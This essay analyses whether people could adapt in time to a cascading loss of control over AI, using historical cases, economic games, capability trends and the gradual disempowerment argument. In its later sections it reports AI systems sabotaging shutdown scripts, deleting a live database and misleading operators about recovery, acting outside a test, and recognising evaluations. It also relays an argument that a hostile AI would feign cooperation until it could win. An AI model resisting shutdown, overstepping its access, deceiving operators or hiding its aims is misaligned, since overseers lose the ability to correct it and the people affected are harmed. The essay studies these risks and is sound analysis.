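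The committee's own figures suggest that the danger was smaller than people had feared, so adaptation may deserve less of the credit. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected 2–3% of embedded chips, the small processors built into machinery, to fail. After tests in the last quarter of 1999, they expected only 0.001% to fail. Countries that had done less to prepare also had surprisingly few problems. The committee suggested that some had caught up in the final two months by copying the repairs of countries ahead of them, which would count as adaptation, and that backup plans had worked better than expected. But it also admitted that little was known about how heavily other countries relied on computers, so some may have had less to avert.

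The committee judged the Y2K spending necessary, but Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste* objects that the committee's report avoided any deep inquiry into whether the money was well spent. Nobody knows how large a disaster the repairs prevented, so Y2K is weaker evidence of sleepwalk bias than it first appears.

The circumstances were also unusually favourable. Everyone knew the deadline. Each organisation could repair its own systems and would suffer if it didn't, and the date errors didn't prevent programmers from fixing them. Even so, the public's reaction could have done damage. The committee credits Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, with preventing stockpiling and a flight from American investments by reassuring people about the state of preparations.

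### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

People had almost no time to react to the stock-market flash crash. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 futures contracts based on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the official report, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, the group used an automatic program that aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

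High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts at first, then began to sell them, often to one another. This pushed up the trading volume, so the program sold faster. By 2:45:28, less than 1% of the morning's buy orders remained. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading for five seconds. *The Flash Crash, Two Years On* (Biesenbach and Cipriani, 2012) describes how buy orders arrived during the pause and prices steadied once trading resumed.

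By then, the trouble had spread to individual shares. Dealers who saw implausible prices stopped trading to check their data. This was sensible for each dealer, but it left many shares with almost no buyers. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. According to testimony by the SEC, the American stock-market regulator, the Dow Jones index lost 573 points in the five minutes to 2:47 p.m., leaving it 9.16% below the previous day's close. The dealers returned once they trusted their data, and by 3:08 p.m. most prices were close to normal.

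On 10 June, five weeks after the crash, the SEC (2010) approved rules requiring all American exchanges to pause trading in an S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. Davis Polk's *SEC Approves “Limit Up-Limit Down” Plan and Tighter Circuit Breakers* reports that the SEC approved price limits for individual shares and tighter safeguards for the whole market on 31 May 2012, and that exchanges planned to introduce them in February 2013.

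Optimists can fairly cite this as a cascade that people stopped and then learned from. But the pause worked because engineers had installed it beforehand. Nobody could have diagnosed the problem and agreed on a response within five seconds. The older market-wide safeguards didn't trigger because the 9.16% fall was below their threshold.

In the 2010 Flash Crash, a measure of one-sided trading reached its highest level ever at 2:30 p.m., two minutes before the large sale began. That could have served as a warning, but researchers calculated the measure only afterwards. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-speed traders responded to price changes in the same way as on the previous three days, so their behaviour would not have alerted anyone. The new rules also came after the damage, which is acceptable only when the first failure is survivable.

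### The cod that everyone was counting

Off Newfoundland, by contrast, people had years of warning and knew the remedy, which was to catch fewer fish. Oceans North's *Twenty-seven years after the cod collapse we still haven't learned our lesson* (2019) lists the signs. Inshore crews caught less each year despite fishing harder, the cod were getting smaller, and from 1987 the government's own surveys showed dramatic drops. The offshore fleet still had good catches, which on their own would have suggested a healthy stock, but they came from a shrinking area further south.

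A report commissioned by an association of inshore fishers in 1986 or 1987 suggested that the fisheries department was overestimating the cod stock by more than 100%. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Cod Moratorium of 1992*, an internal review confirmed this in 1989 and scientists recommended halving the quotas, but the federal government ignored them. Oceans North attributes the inaction mainly to fear of what large cuts would do to jobs and communities. *The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery, 1992), a background paper for Canada's parliament, covers three official inquiries between 1982 and 1990, so the problem did not lack official attention.

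By 1992, the stock of breeding cod had fallen to 1% of its estimated peak, and the fisheries minister, John Crosbie, announced a two-year ban on fishing that ended up lasting until 2024. Goodlede's *As Northern cod stocks rebound, Newfoundlanders are expressing cautious optimism* puts the jobs lost at 30,000. Earlier cuts might not have prevented the whole collapse, which *Signatures of the collapse and incipient recovery of an overexploited marine ecosystem* attributes to both decades of overfishing and a long spell of cold water. But the government knew the stock was in trouble when it made its choice.

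The cod did recover, slowly. *Current freezing and thawing scenarios employed by North Atlantic fisheries* cites official estimates of 9,800 tonnes of cod in 1995 and 481,300 in 2016. VOCM's *DFO says Northern Cod in 'Healthy Zone'* (2026) reported that the fisheries department declared the stock healthy in June 2026 and raised quotas by 55%. *In cod we trust* (Forward, 2026) describes the mood in Newfoundland as cautious optimism. The new quota of 59,000 tonnes is still less than a quarter of the 266,000 tonnes allowed in 1988.

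The cod collapse is strong evidence against the idea that people act in time once they see a danger. Cutting the quota would have put people out of work immediately, while the benefit was years away and uncertain. A government that learned its public services relied too heavily on one AI system would face a similar choice, because replacing the system would be expensive now and the system might never fail.

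### Cooperating when nobody knows where the threshold is

Averting most large dangers also requires several parties to act together. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested how well people do this when they know a threshold exists, in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and divided them into 40 groups of ten.

Each player had €11 to spend and could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost about €15. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged to buy a number of chips themselves, but neither was binding. Ten groups played each version of the game.

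| Chips needed | Loss per player | Average chips bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10–20 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| 100–200 | €15 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| 100–200 | €10–20 | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

Where the table gives a range, a spinning wheel determined the exact value after everyone had bought their chips. Uncertainty about the size of the loss didn't harm cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold ruined it. Groups that didn't know the threshold proposed higher targets than groups that did, and pledged slightly more, but most of their players then bought fewer chips than they had pledged.

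If the threshold is known to be 150 and everyone else buys 15 chips, a player who skips one expensive chip and buys only 14 saves €1 but loses €15. If the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip lowers the chance of the loss by at most one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the usual €0.05. The buyer therefore spends €1 to gain €0.20, even though the ten members together gain €2.

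The same reasoning gives a dividing line. If the possible thresholds span a range of width W, an expensive chip pays for itself only when

15/W + 0.05 ≥ 1

so W can be at most about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this with five different ranges and 100 players for each. With a range of 145–155, four of the ten groups avoided the loss for certain, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. With 140–160, every group failed, as did every group with 135–165. The results for the known threshold and for 100–200 match those of 2012 so closely that they probably come from the same games, so the new evidence is in the three narrower ranges.

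In these games, people's willingness to avoid a threshold changed fairly abruptly at a certain point. This makes it harder to use the first two objections to cascade models together. If nobody can locate a threshold in human control over AI, that is a reason to doubt it exists. But if it does exist, not knowing where it is makes competing firms or countries less likely to stop short of it.

A warning partway through might help. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 240 people play a similar game over ten rounds in groups of six. Some groups knew they needed to pay in a total of $120. Others knew only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240, and some of these groups received a warning halfway through the game, which narrowed the range.

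| What the group knew | Groups that paid in at least $120 |
|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | 30% |
| $0–240, then $84–156 | 40% |
| $0–240, then $108–132 | 70% |

The precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half. The increase in success from 30% to 70% was not statistically significant, because there were only ten groups of each kind. Only two of the ten groups given the precise warning paid the $132 that would have made them completely safe. A late warning can therefore revive cooperation, but it would have to be far more precise than any warning available for AI.

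The games leave out some things that help in practice, such as visible damage before the end and penalties for those who pay too little. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which restricts trade with countries that stay out. Such a penalty gives each country a reason to join even when it doesn't know how close the danger is. For AI, this suggests that adaptation would depend more on enforceable agreements than on how frightened people were.

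### Threats that weaken the response

The Canadian government could still have cut the cod quota in 1989, and the players could still have bought more chips. *Disempowerment spirals* (Douglas and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) instead considers threats that take away the ability to respond. In its main example, a criminal gang takes over a city by intimidating witnesses and corrupting the police. Each success leaves fewer people able to resist, which makes the next one easier. HIV similarly destroys the immune system that would fight it.

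They divide response capacity into three parts. *Reasoning capacity* is the ability to notice a problem and work out what to do. An AI system that wrote misleading reports about its own errors would damage it. *Implementation capacity* is the ability to carry out the chosen response. A company that had dismissed everyone who could do the work by hand would have lost much of it. Groups also need *coordination capacity*, the ability to act together. The distrust that blocks repairs in Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario is a loss of this capacity.

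This is the best reply to the adaptation objection, because it explains how people could see a danger, want to stop it and still fail. It also expands on Kasirzadeh's brief explanation of why local recoveries might not reverse the overall decline. Douglas and Cotton-Barratt accept that people may well bring a spiral under control early. But they argue that the point of no return usually comes well before the damage is complete. For example, a business can lose too many key employees to preserve a healthy culture but stay open for years.

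They admit that they have no tight argument that most existential risks would work this way. Their examples are also as selective as Schubert's list of averted disasters, but in the opposite direction, because they chose cases in which the spiral took hold. Immune systems defeat most infections, and most gangs never take over a city. In several of the examples, help can also come from outside. A national police force can clean up a corrupt city, and HIV patients can take drugs that other people make. A country that lost control of its AI systems might get help from its neighbours, but nobody outside could help if humanity as a whole lost control.

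Some readers of the essay replied that institutions defend themselves once a threat does them serious and visible damage. One gave the example of airport security, which few Americans took seriously before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and which the government then greatly strengthened. The same reader was more worried about a sudden threat that destroys institutions' defences in a single strike.

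Another concluded that if people react to open hostility, an AI system with hostile goals would do better to appear cooperative until it could win quickly. Adaptation would then make slow, visible takeovers less likely but offer little protection against hidden ones. This argument applies only to AI systems that plan against people, and the many small harms in Kasirzadeh's hypothesis need no such plan. But some of those harms may be just as hard to see, because handing work to AI often feels like gaining power. Someone who gets a finished report from a one-line request has no obvious reason to feel less in control.

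Another comment compared the process to a bank failure, in which the bank may be beyond saving before anything appears to happen. An organisation can't be sure it can still do something until it tries, which is another argument for regular drills. Without them, the first test may come during an emergency.

### How long people have

The time people have to respond to a harm depends on how quickly it grows. Suppose they notice it when it reaches 1% of its maximum and can no longer stop it once it reaches 50%. Between those points it grows 50-fold, which takes about 5.6 doublings (log₂ 50). People then have about 68 months to respond if the harm doubles every year, and about 23 months if it doubles every four months.

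The historical cases give an idea of how long responses take. The table compares them with the two deadlines.

| Response | Time taken | Left of 68 months | Left of 23 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash to first new trading pauses | 1 month | 67 | 22 |
| Flash crash to planned start of price limits | 33 months | 35 | too late |
| First hearing on the year-2000 bug to the deadline | 44 months | 24 | too late |
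| First steep drops in cod surveys to the fishing ban | about 60 months | 8 | too late |

The comparison is only rough, because none of these problems doubled on a regular schedule and politics, not the time needed to arrange it, delayed the fishing ban. But it shows that people who respond quickly enough to slow problems could still be too late for a fast one, even if nobody ignored the signs. The later they notice, the less time they have. If they notice a harm only at 10%, they have 28 months left if it doubles yearly and nine if it doubles every four months.

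A simple equation shows where a point of no return could come from. Let h be the harm as a share of its maximum, g the rate at which it grows when nobody responds, and r the strength of a full response. If the harm weakens the response in proportion to its own size, its net growth rate is

g − r(1 − h)

The harm shrinks as long as h is below 1 − g/r. A response twice as strong as the growth (r = 2g) shrinks the harm only while it is below 50%. In this model, the threshold exists only because the harm weakens the response. If it didn't, the net growth rate would be g − r at every level of harm, and people could reverse the harm even from 90%.

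The equation also shows that the 23 months may be too generous. A harm that doubles every four months grows three times as fast as one that doubles yearly. If the response stays as strong as before, g is larger than r, and people can't stop the harm at any level. They would need a stronger response as well as a faster one. Douglas and Cotton-Barratt think new tools could greatly increase people's capacity to respond. If AI helped people find and fix faults, r might rise along with g, but only while they could trust its help.

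### When adaptation works

The cases, the games and the equation point to four conditions:

- People can see the harm, or at least a reliable sign of it. Good offshore catches hid the decline of the cod, and an AI system that performs well can hide how much its users have forgotten.
- They have enough time to respond, or have installed a safeguard that acts for them, like the pause in Chicago.
- Someone is both able and willing to act. The ecologists who halted a lake's algal bloom controlled the fertiliser themselves, whereas rival AI companies would each have to trust the others to hold back.
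- The threat does not weaken the response. Programmers could repair a date fault with their skills intact, but staff who have handed over their work for years may no longer have the skills to take it back.

Different AI harms meet these conditions to different degrees. A chatbot that gives customers wrong refunds costs its owner money immediately, so the owner will probably fix it. A gradual loss of expertise across a profession may not cost any single employer enough to make them act. If people correct the visible and costly failures first, pressure should build more slowly than in a cascade model without adaptation. But the remaining harms would mostly be ones that people overlook or find too expensive to fix, and a record of successful repairs could make those harms seem less dangerous than they are.

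## What the record of deployed AI shows so far

Most people have had access to capable AI systems for only a few years, so the record is short. Researchers can still use it to check whether changes happened suddenly or gradually, and whether anyone reversed them.

### A slope that is getting steeper

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their capability by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to the models. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete with a 50% success rate.

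In March 2025, Bloom, Broadley and colleagues put the longest time horizon at about 50 minutes and found that it had been doubling every seven months. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. Growth from 50 minutes to 27 hours in 20 months is about five doublings, or one every four months, which roughly matches the reported 3.6 months even though the tasks changed.

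The doubling time shortened in stages. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put it at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The latest figure, 3.6 months, is about 110 days. Greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments for a leap to eight hours by August 2025, because companies were greatly expanding a training method that rewards successful attempts. Progress did speed up, but there weren't "any very large jumps".

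A steady trend can still look like a jump. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, when the best model at the time managed about five. Within weeks a new model reached about 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). But the margin of error for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and November's figure of 27 hours is close to the original prediction, though it was measured on different tasks.

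METR's trend in AI time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. A consistent error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short, but it would leave the doubling time unchanged because it would scale every horizon equally.

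It is less clear how far the trend extends beyond tasks with checkable answers. The research group Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, but those measures mostly covered programming and mathematics, where a computer can verify the result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's tests of judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

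AI's measured performance is also lower in everyday work. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take two to four hours, and fail 75% of one kind of complex coding task. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such company data with forecasts extrapolated from benchmarks. One extrapolation has AI completing tasks of 26.7 hours 80% of the time. That length is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate and 177 times Google's, so the companies' estimates are about 12 and 9 minutes. The gap is partly due to the extrapolation being for the best models available, but Naam still finds a gap of 33 to 41 times for matching models.

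This affects estimates of how close a threshold might be. At the benchmark rate, a 27-hour horizon would grow to a working year of about 2,000 hours in 22 months. If real work lags as far behind the benchmarks as Naam calculates, AI would be much further from running a large project alone.

But a smooth rise in capability is not evidence against a cascade. In the cubic equation, the control parameter also rises smoothly up to the moment the system tips. AI capability is one of the pressures on human control. METR's trend shows how fast that pressure is growing, but it does not show whether control would give way gradually or all at once.

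### How smooth progress can produce sudden results

Suppose an AI system must get all 50 steps of a task right. If it succeeds at each step independently with probability p, it completes the task with probability p⁵⁰.

| Success at each step | Success at the 50-step task | Number of steps it completes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 7 |
| 95% | 8% | 14 |
| 99% | 61% | 69 |

A company that tried the system at 95% success per step would probably judge it useless, and one that tried it at 99% might hand over the work. This process doesn't have two stable states, although the change could look like a threshold. If the success rate per step fell back to 95%, success at the whole task would return to 8%. The last column also suggests how a steady reduction in errors could produce METR's trend, because halving a small error rate roughly doubles the number of steps a system can manage.

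Real tasks are less uniform than a chain of equal, independent steps. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks close to its time horizon, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If all tasks of that length were such chains, it would have had mixed results on most of them. Some tasks apparently contain a step that the model can't do at all. Models can also correct their mistakes, and Bloom and colleagues attribute much of the growth in the time horizon to this ability and to greater reliability.

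Researchers have reported "emergent abilities", skills that seemed to appear abruptly once language models reached a certain size. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from measuring the skills with all-or-nothing scoring. If only exact answers count, a model that gets four digits of a five-digit sum right scores zero. When they gave partial credit, the same models' scores rose smoothly with size.

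The time horizon raises a similar problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A small improvement could take a model's horizon from 2 minutes to 30 and look like a leap. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no measure of AI capability has equal steps as degrees Celsius do. Benchmarks can rank models, but they cannot show whether a model is a large or small improvement over the one before.

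If Lewis is right, whether a change was a jump or a slope often has no firm answer, because a new scale can stretch or flatten the curve. Whether the change reverses depends less on the choice of scale. If the pressure returns to its old level and the system does not return to its old state, every scale that distinguishes the two states will show the difference. But AI capability has only gone up, so the record contains very few cases in which anyone lowered the pressure to see whether the system would return to its old state.

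### AI that speeds up AI research

Feedback can steepen a trend, and AI companies now use AI to develop AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR estimated Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They calculate that AI alone speeds up Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times, and they now expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027.

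This is good evidence that a reinforcing loop exists, but a single speed-up does not show whether the loop can sustain itself. Suppose each doubling of capability takes 20% more research than the last because the easy ideas run out. If each doubling also makes research 10% faster, the next one takes 9% longer (1.2/1.1), and progress slows. If each doubling makes research 30% faster instead, the next one takes 8% less time (1.2/1.3). If the first doubling took 3.6 months, an endless series of these shortening doublings would fit into just under four years. Capability can't double endlessly, so some other limit would have to intervene, but the curve would become almost vertical without any visible break.

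The shrinking doubling times since 2024 are consistent with the second case, but they would also be expected if companies had simply spent more on training.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people at the company still set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. It also describes rapidly growing use of agents, and Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) gives the company's estimate that agents do three days of work for every day of work by its human researchers. Managers can still make the final decisions while relying more and more on agents' results, and a count of who signs off would not show that change.

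### What happens to people's skills

Two studies have measured how people perform without AI after they have worked with it. In a trial with nearly 1,000 secondary-school students in Turkey, Bastani and colleagues gave some students GPT-4 for mathematics practice over four 90-minute sessions. These students did better in practice, but scored 17% lower in exams without AI than students who had never had it. A third group, which used a version that gave hints instead of answers, did no worse in the exams than the students who had never had AI.

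Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists, who look for growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Before their clinics used AI to help spot growths, the doctors found them in 28.4% of examinations. After about three months with AI, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it. The study had no comparison group of doctors without AI, so changes in workload or patients may explain part of the fall.

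The endoscopists apparently got worse at something they could already do. The students learned less than their classmates but may have lost nothing, since the trial didn't compare them with their own earlier level. Park and colleagues fit a forgetting rate to both studies in their model of skill and delegation, which treats the students' failure to learn as if it were forgetting. For a society, one generation forgetting a skill may matter less than the next never learning it, since people who have never had a skill can't brush it up.

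Neither study's data can show whether the change was sudden or gradual. Park and colleagues put the endoscopists' rate of decline at 2% a week. If that continued for a year, the doctors would lose 65% of their skill and find growths in only about 10% of examinations. But the same data would fit a single drop in the first week and no decline after that, perhaps because the doctors became less watchful. Another measurement a few months later would show which pattern was right.

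Skills also fade at very different rates. Park and colleagues cite a study in which 38% of airline pilots failed basic tests of situational awareness after long use of autopilots, while their physical flying skills held up well. Park and colleagues say their forgetting rates differ by a factor of about 25, but they get this figure by comparing a rate per session with a rate per month. On a monthly basis, the endoscopists' rate is more than 40 times the pilots'. A profession could therefore lose some skills within months and keep others for decades, which would make a decline across a whole society look gradual even if particular skills disappeared quickly.

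Neither study measured recovery. Park and colleagues write that students who kept practising "recovered fully", and they take this as support for a model with two stable outcomes. But those students had received hints, which the same paper reports prevented the decline altogether, so they had nothing to recover from. The clinics could test recovery by switching off the AI for three months and checking whether the doctors' detection rate returned to 28.4%.

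### How companies and governments have responded

The closest thing to a jump in the recent record came in April 2026, when Anthropic judged that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so much better at hacking that it should not go on general release, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. In June, Epoch AI examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. Its practical advantage in finding flaws was unclear.

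On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The restriction, which had lasted about two months, is a fair example of reflexive adaptation, because the company saw a danger in advance and changed its plans. It was also an easy case, because one company controlled the model, could decide alone, and gave up only some sales. With a seven-month lead, similar abilities would, on trend, have arrived by about November, so the restriction allowed time to prepare but did not remove the danger.

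In July, during a trial by the UK government's AI Security Institute, an Anthropic model acted against a real software project outside the test. The institute reported that no harm resulted. Both organisations investigated and published their findings in October. In reruns, newer models misbehaved less often but remarked more often that they were in a test. The improvement may therefore come partly from models recognising tests, which would make future tests less informative. Three months is quick for a public inquiry, but at METR's rate the time horizon would have grown by almost 80% in that time.

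Companies also began to allow outside assessment. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. This should help people notice problems, which is the first part of response capacity. But assessors cannot always share what they learn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, but a government that wanted to check the reasoning would have to take much of it on trust.

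All these responses improved oversight or limited who could use a model, but none slowed the rise in capability. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist hopes for a slowdown. A slowdown would reduce the pressure only if several companies took part, and the experiments on uncertain thresholds suggest that this would be hard to arrange.

### Chinese models that may take years to remove

One claim that AI adoption would be slow to reverse comes from the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives. In November 2026 they reported that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They warned that removing the models later would take years, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* in The Record.

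If the chairmen are right, companies can come to depend on these models much faster than they can stop using them. That fits the worry that small choices, each sensible on its own, add up to something hard to undo. But the warning is a forecast by politicians who want to keep these models out of federal contracts, and no one has yet tested it by removing the models on a large scale.

Even if companies took years to stop using the Chinese models, that alone would not be evidence of hysteresis. Companies chose the models because they were cheap, easy to customise and good enough. If American models became slightly better value and companies switched back over three years, the change would be slow, but it would still have followed the change in value. With hysteresis, companies would keep the Chinese models even after the original reasons for choosing them had gone, perhaps because they had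 built their software and staff training around them. A regulator could look for this by comparing the price difference that led companies to adopt the models with the one needed to make them leave.

This kind of dependence also differs from losing control of an AI system. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can switch it off, and the Chinese developer can't stop it from working, so the company has more control than it would with a rented model. But nobody can recall every copy, which leaves the developer and governments with less control.

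### What a record without a cascade can show

Nothing in this record amounts to a tipping cascade. That would be true whether no threshold exists or AI has not yet reached one.

A record without trouble can make it less likely that a threshold exists, but slightly more likely that the next step crosses one. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that no threshold exists, and spreads the other 50% evenly over the next ten doublings of AI capability, so that each doubling has a 5% chance of crossing a threshold. If five doublings then pass without trouble, the chance that a threshold still lies ahead falls from 50% to 33% (0.25/0.75), but the chance that the next doubling will cross it rises from 5% to 6.7% (0.05/0.75).

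The figures are invented, and a different starting belief would give different results. Someone who had thought the threshold was most likely to be among the early doublings would now be less worried about the next one. But anyone who cites the calm so far as proof that the next model is safe needs a separate argument about where thresholds would be.

### Which warning signs to watch

More years of the same record will say little unless people measure the right things. The Institute for Security and Technology proposes seven indicators of loss of control, borrowing a method that intelligence agencies use to anticipate attacks:

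- *Scheming*: secretly pursuing the wrong goals while appearing to comply.
- *Manipulation*: exploiting vulnerable users or weak oversight.
- *Deception*: creating false beliefs in people.
- *Self-preservation*: avoiding shutdown or correction.
- *Unauthorized resource acquisition*: obtaining access, money or computing power without permission.
- *Goal misgeneralization*: learning a goal that works in training but fails elsewhere.
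- *Drift*: gradually losing good behaviour after release.

The institute argues that researchers have already seen all seven, in experiments or in real use. In one laboratory test, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. Clearer instructions made sabotage less common in some of the models tested but did not end it. In 2025, a coding assistant deleted a company's live database, created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly told its operators that they could not restore the data.

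A scale from 0 to 5 turns such observations into a warning level. At level 1, the signs appear only in research. Level 2 means isolated incidents in real use, level 3 means a consistent pattern, and level 4 means widespread incidents with concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, corrections no longer work. The institute takes no position on the current level.

The scale would be hard to apply as written. The database incident was isolated, which suggests level 2. But the institute finds three indicators in it (deception, self-preservation and scheming), and level 4's description includes three indicators in a single case, along with concealment and measurable harm. The incident's level depends on whether a case must meet all the criteria for a level or only one.

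Another weakness of counting incidents is that the count depends on how much AI is used. If companies gave AI agents 100 times as many tasks and the agents failed a tenth as often, the number of incidents would still rise tenfold. The warning level might go up even though each system had become more reliable. An incident rate would avoid this, but calculating one requires companies to report how much they use AI as well as what went wrong.

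All seven indicators also describe how AI systems behave. They would help to detect a system that resists its operators, but Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis does not depend on such a system. None of the indicators would show that a hospital had lost the staff who could work without its software, or that several banks had come to rely on the same model.

The institute's scale includes a threshold beyond which people can't restore systems to a safe state "without destructive measures". The institute gives no evidence for where this threshold lies. The lake experiments suggest a way to look for it, because the lakes recovered more slowly from small disturbances before they tipped. Companies could record how long they take to notice each AI failure, stop the system and restore normal service, and publish the times for failures of similar size. If these times grew from hours to days, that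 would be a warning even if the number of incidents fell.

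## Would a smooth decline also be reversible?

A smooth decline in human control could still be irreversible. Someone who rejects the cascade model may expect people to lose control in proportion to the causes of the loss and to regain it when they remove those causes, but these are separate claims that need separate evidence. Ice sheets can melt slowly and still be impossible to restore. Similarly, the hundred elements with different tipping values failed gradually, but none of them recovered when the pressure fell back to zero.

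### Four ways to lose control

| | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | A hospital hands a little more scheduling to AI each year. When the managers grow uneasy, staff take the work back over a few months. | AI companies gradually replace workers as a government's main source of tax. Officials pay less and less attention to voters, who have no way left to make them listen. |
| Abrupt | A faulty update stops the AI systems at several banks overnight. Engineers restore the old version the next day. | AI systems that design their own successors improve so fast that within a year nobody can correct or stop them. |

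A smooth decline could be reversible in the mathematical sense and still last for ever. With hysteresis, control stays lost even after the pressure drops. An element with no tipping point can recover, but only if the pressure on it falls. If that pressure is AI's ability to do people's work more cheaply, it is unlikely to fall, because companies rarely forget how to build something profitable.

Sienicki and Sienicki score human influence from 0 (none) to 1 (strong). A low score means only that people have little influence now. Their disempowerment is permanent only if they have also lost every realistic means of regaining influence. This could happen without any catastrophe, while people are numerous and prosperous.

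### Systems that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, makes the fullest case that a loss of control could be both smooth and permanent. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well largely because they need people. People visibly steer these institutions by voting and shopping. But a government also depends on taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and that dependence restrains it even where nobody votes.

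In the United States, payment for labour has stayed around 60% of GDP for over a century. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages shrink, and so does people's power to decide what the economy produces. Companies that insist on human oversight lose business to companies that don't. People stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which leaves employers with fewer people to hire and another reason to automate.

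The decline might be hard to see at first. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over the last. Workers who judged the danger by their wages would underestimate it until late in the process. The model also shows that steady automation can cause a sudden drop in wages.

The argument about culture is similar. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to die out. If AI systems write, recommend and read much of what circulates, a harmful idea could thrive without human followers. A small early example is "Sydney", an erratic personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users shared its outbursts, the stories ended up in the training data of later models, and models from other companies could adopt the same character after a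 few lines of prompting.

States that live off oil revenue give some idea of what happens when a government needs its citizens less. Their rulers can buy the loyalty of important groups, and people who pay no tax take less part in politics. But even an oil-rich dictator needs soldiers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd. AI could weaken the public further than oil has by replacing those soldiers.

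Kulveit and colleagues argue that if a healthy part of society tried to rescue the others, it might only shift the problem. Voters could tax AI profits and share out the money, for example. The payments would replace lost wages, but people would then depend for their income on a government that no longer depended on their taxes. Companies could meanwhile use their growing profits to influence politicians and public opinion.

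"Gradual Disempowerment" calls the loss of human influence "effectively irreversible" because people's tools for regaining influence would weaken as that influence declined. Strikes work only if someone needs the strikers' labour, and revolts are more likely to succeed if the army might change sides. A country that limited AI to protect its citizens' influence could also fall behind countries that didn't, and the more a rule costs a company, the more the company gains by evading it. The paper therefore predicts that such limits would mostly be stopgaps, though it says people can still intervene now.

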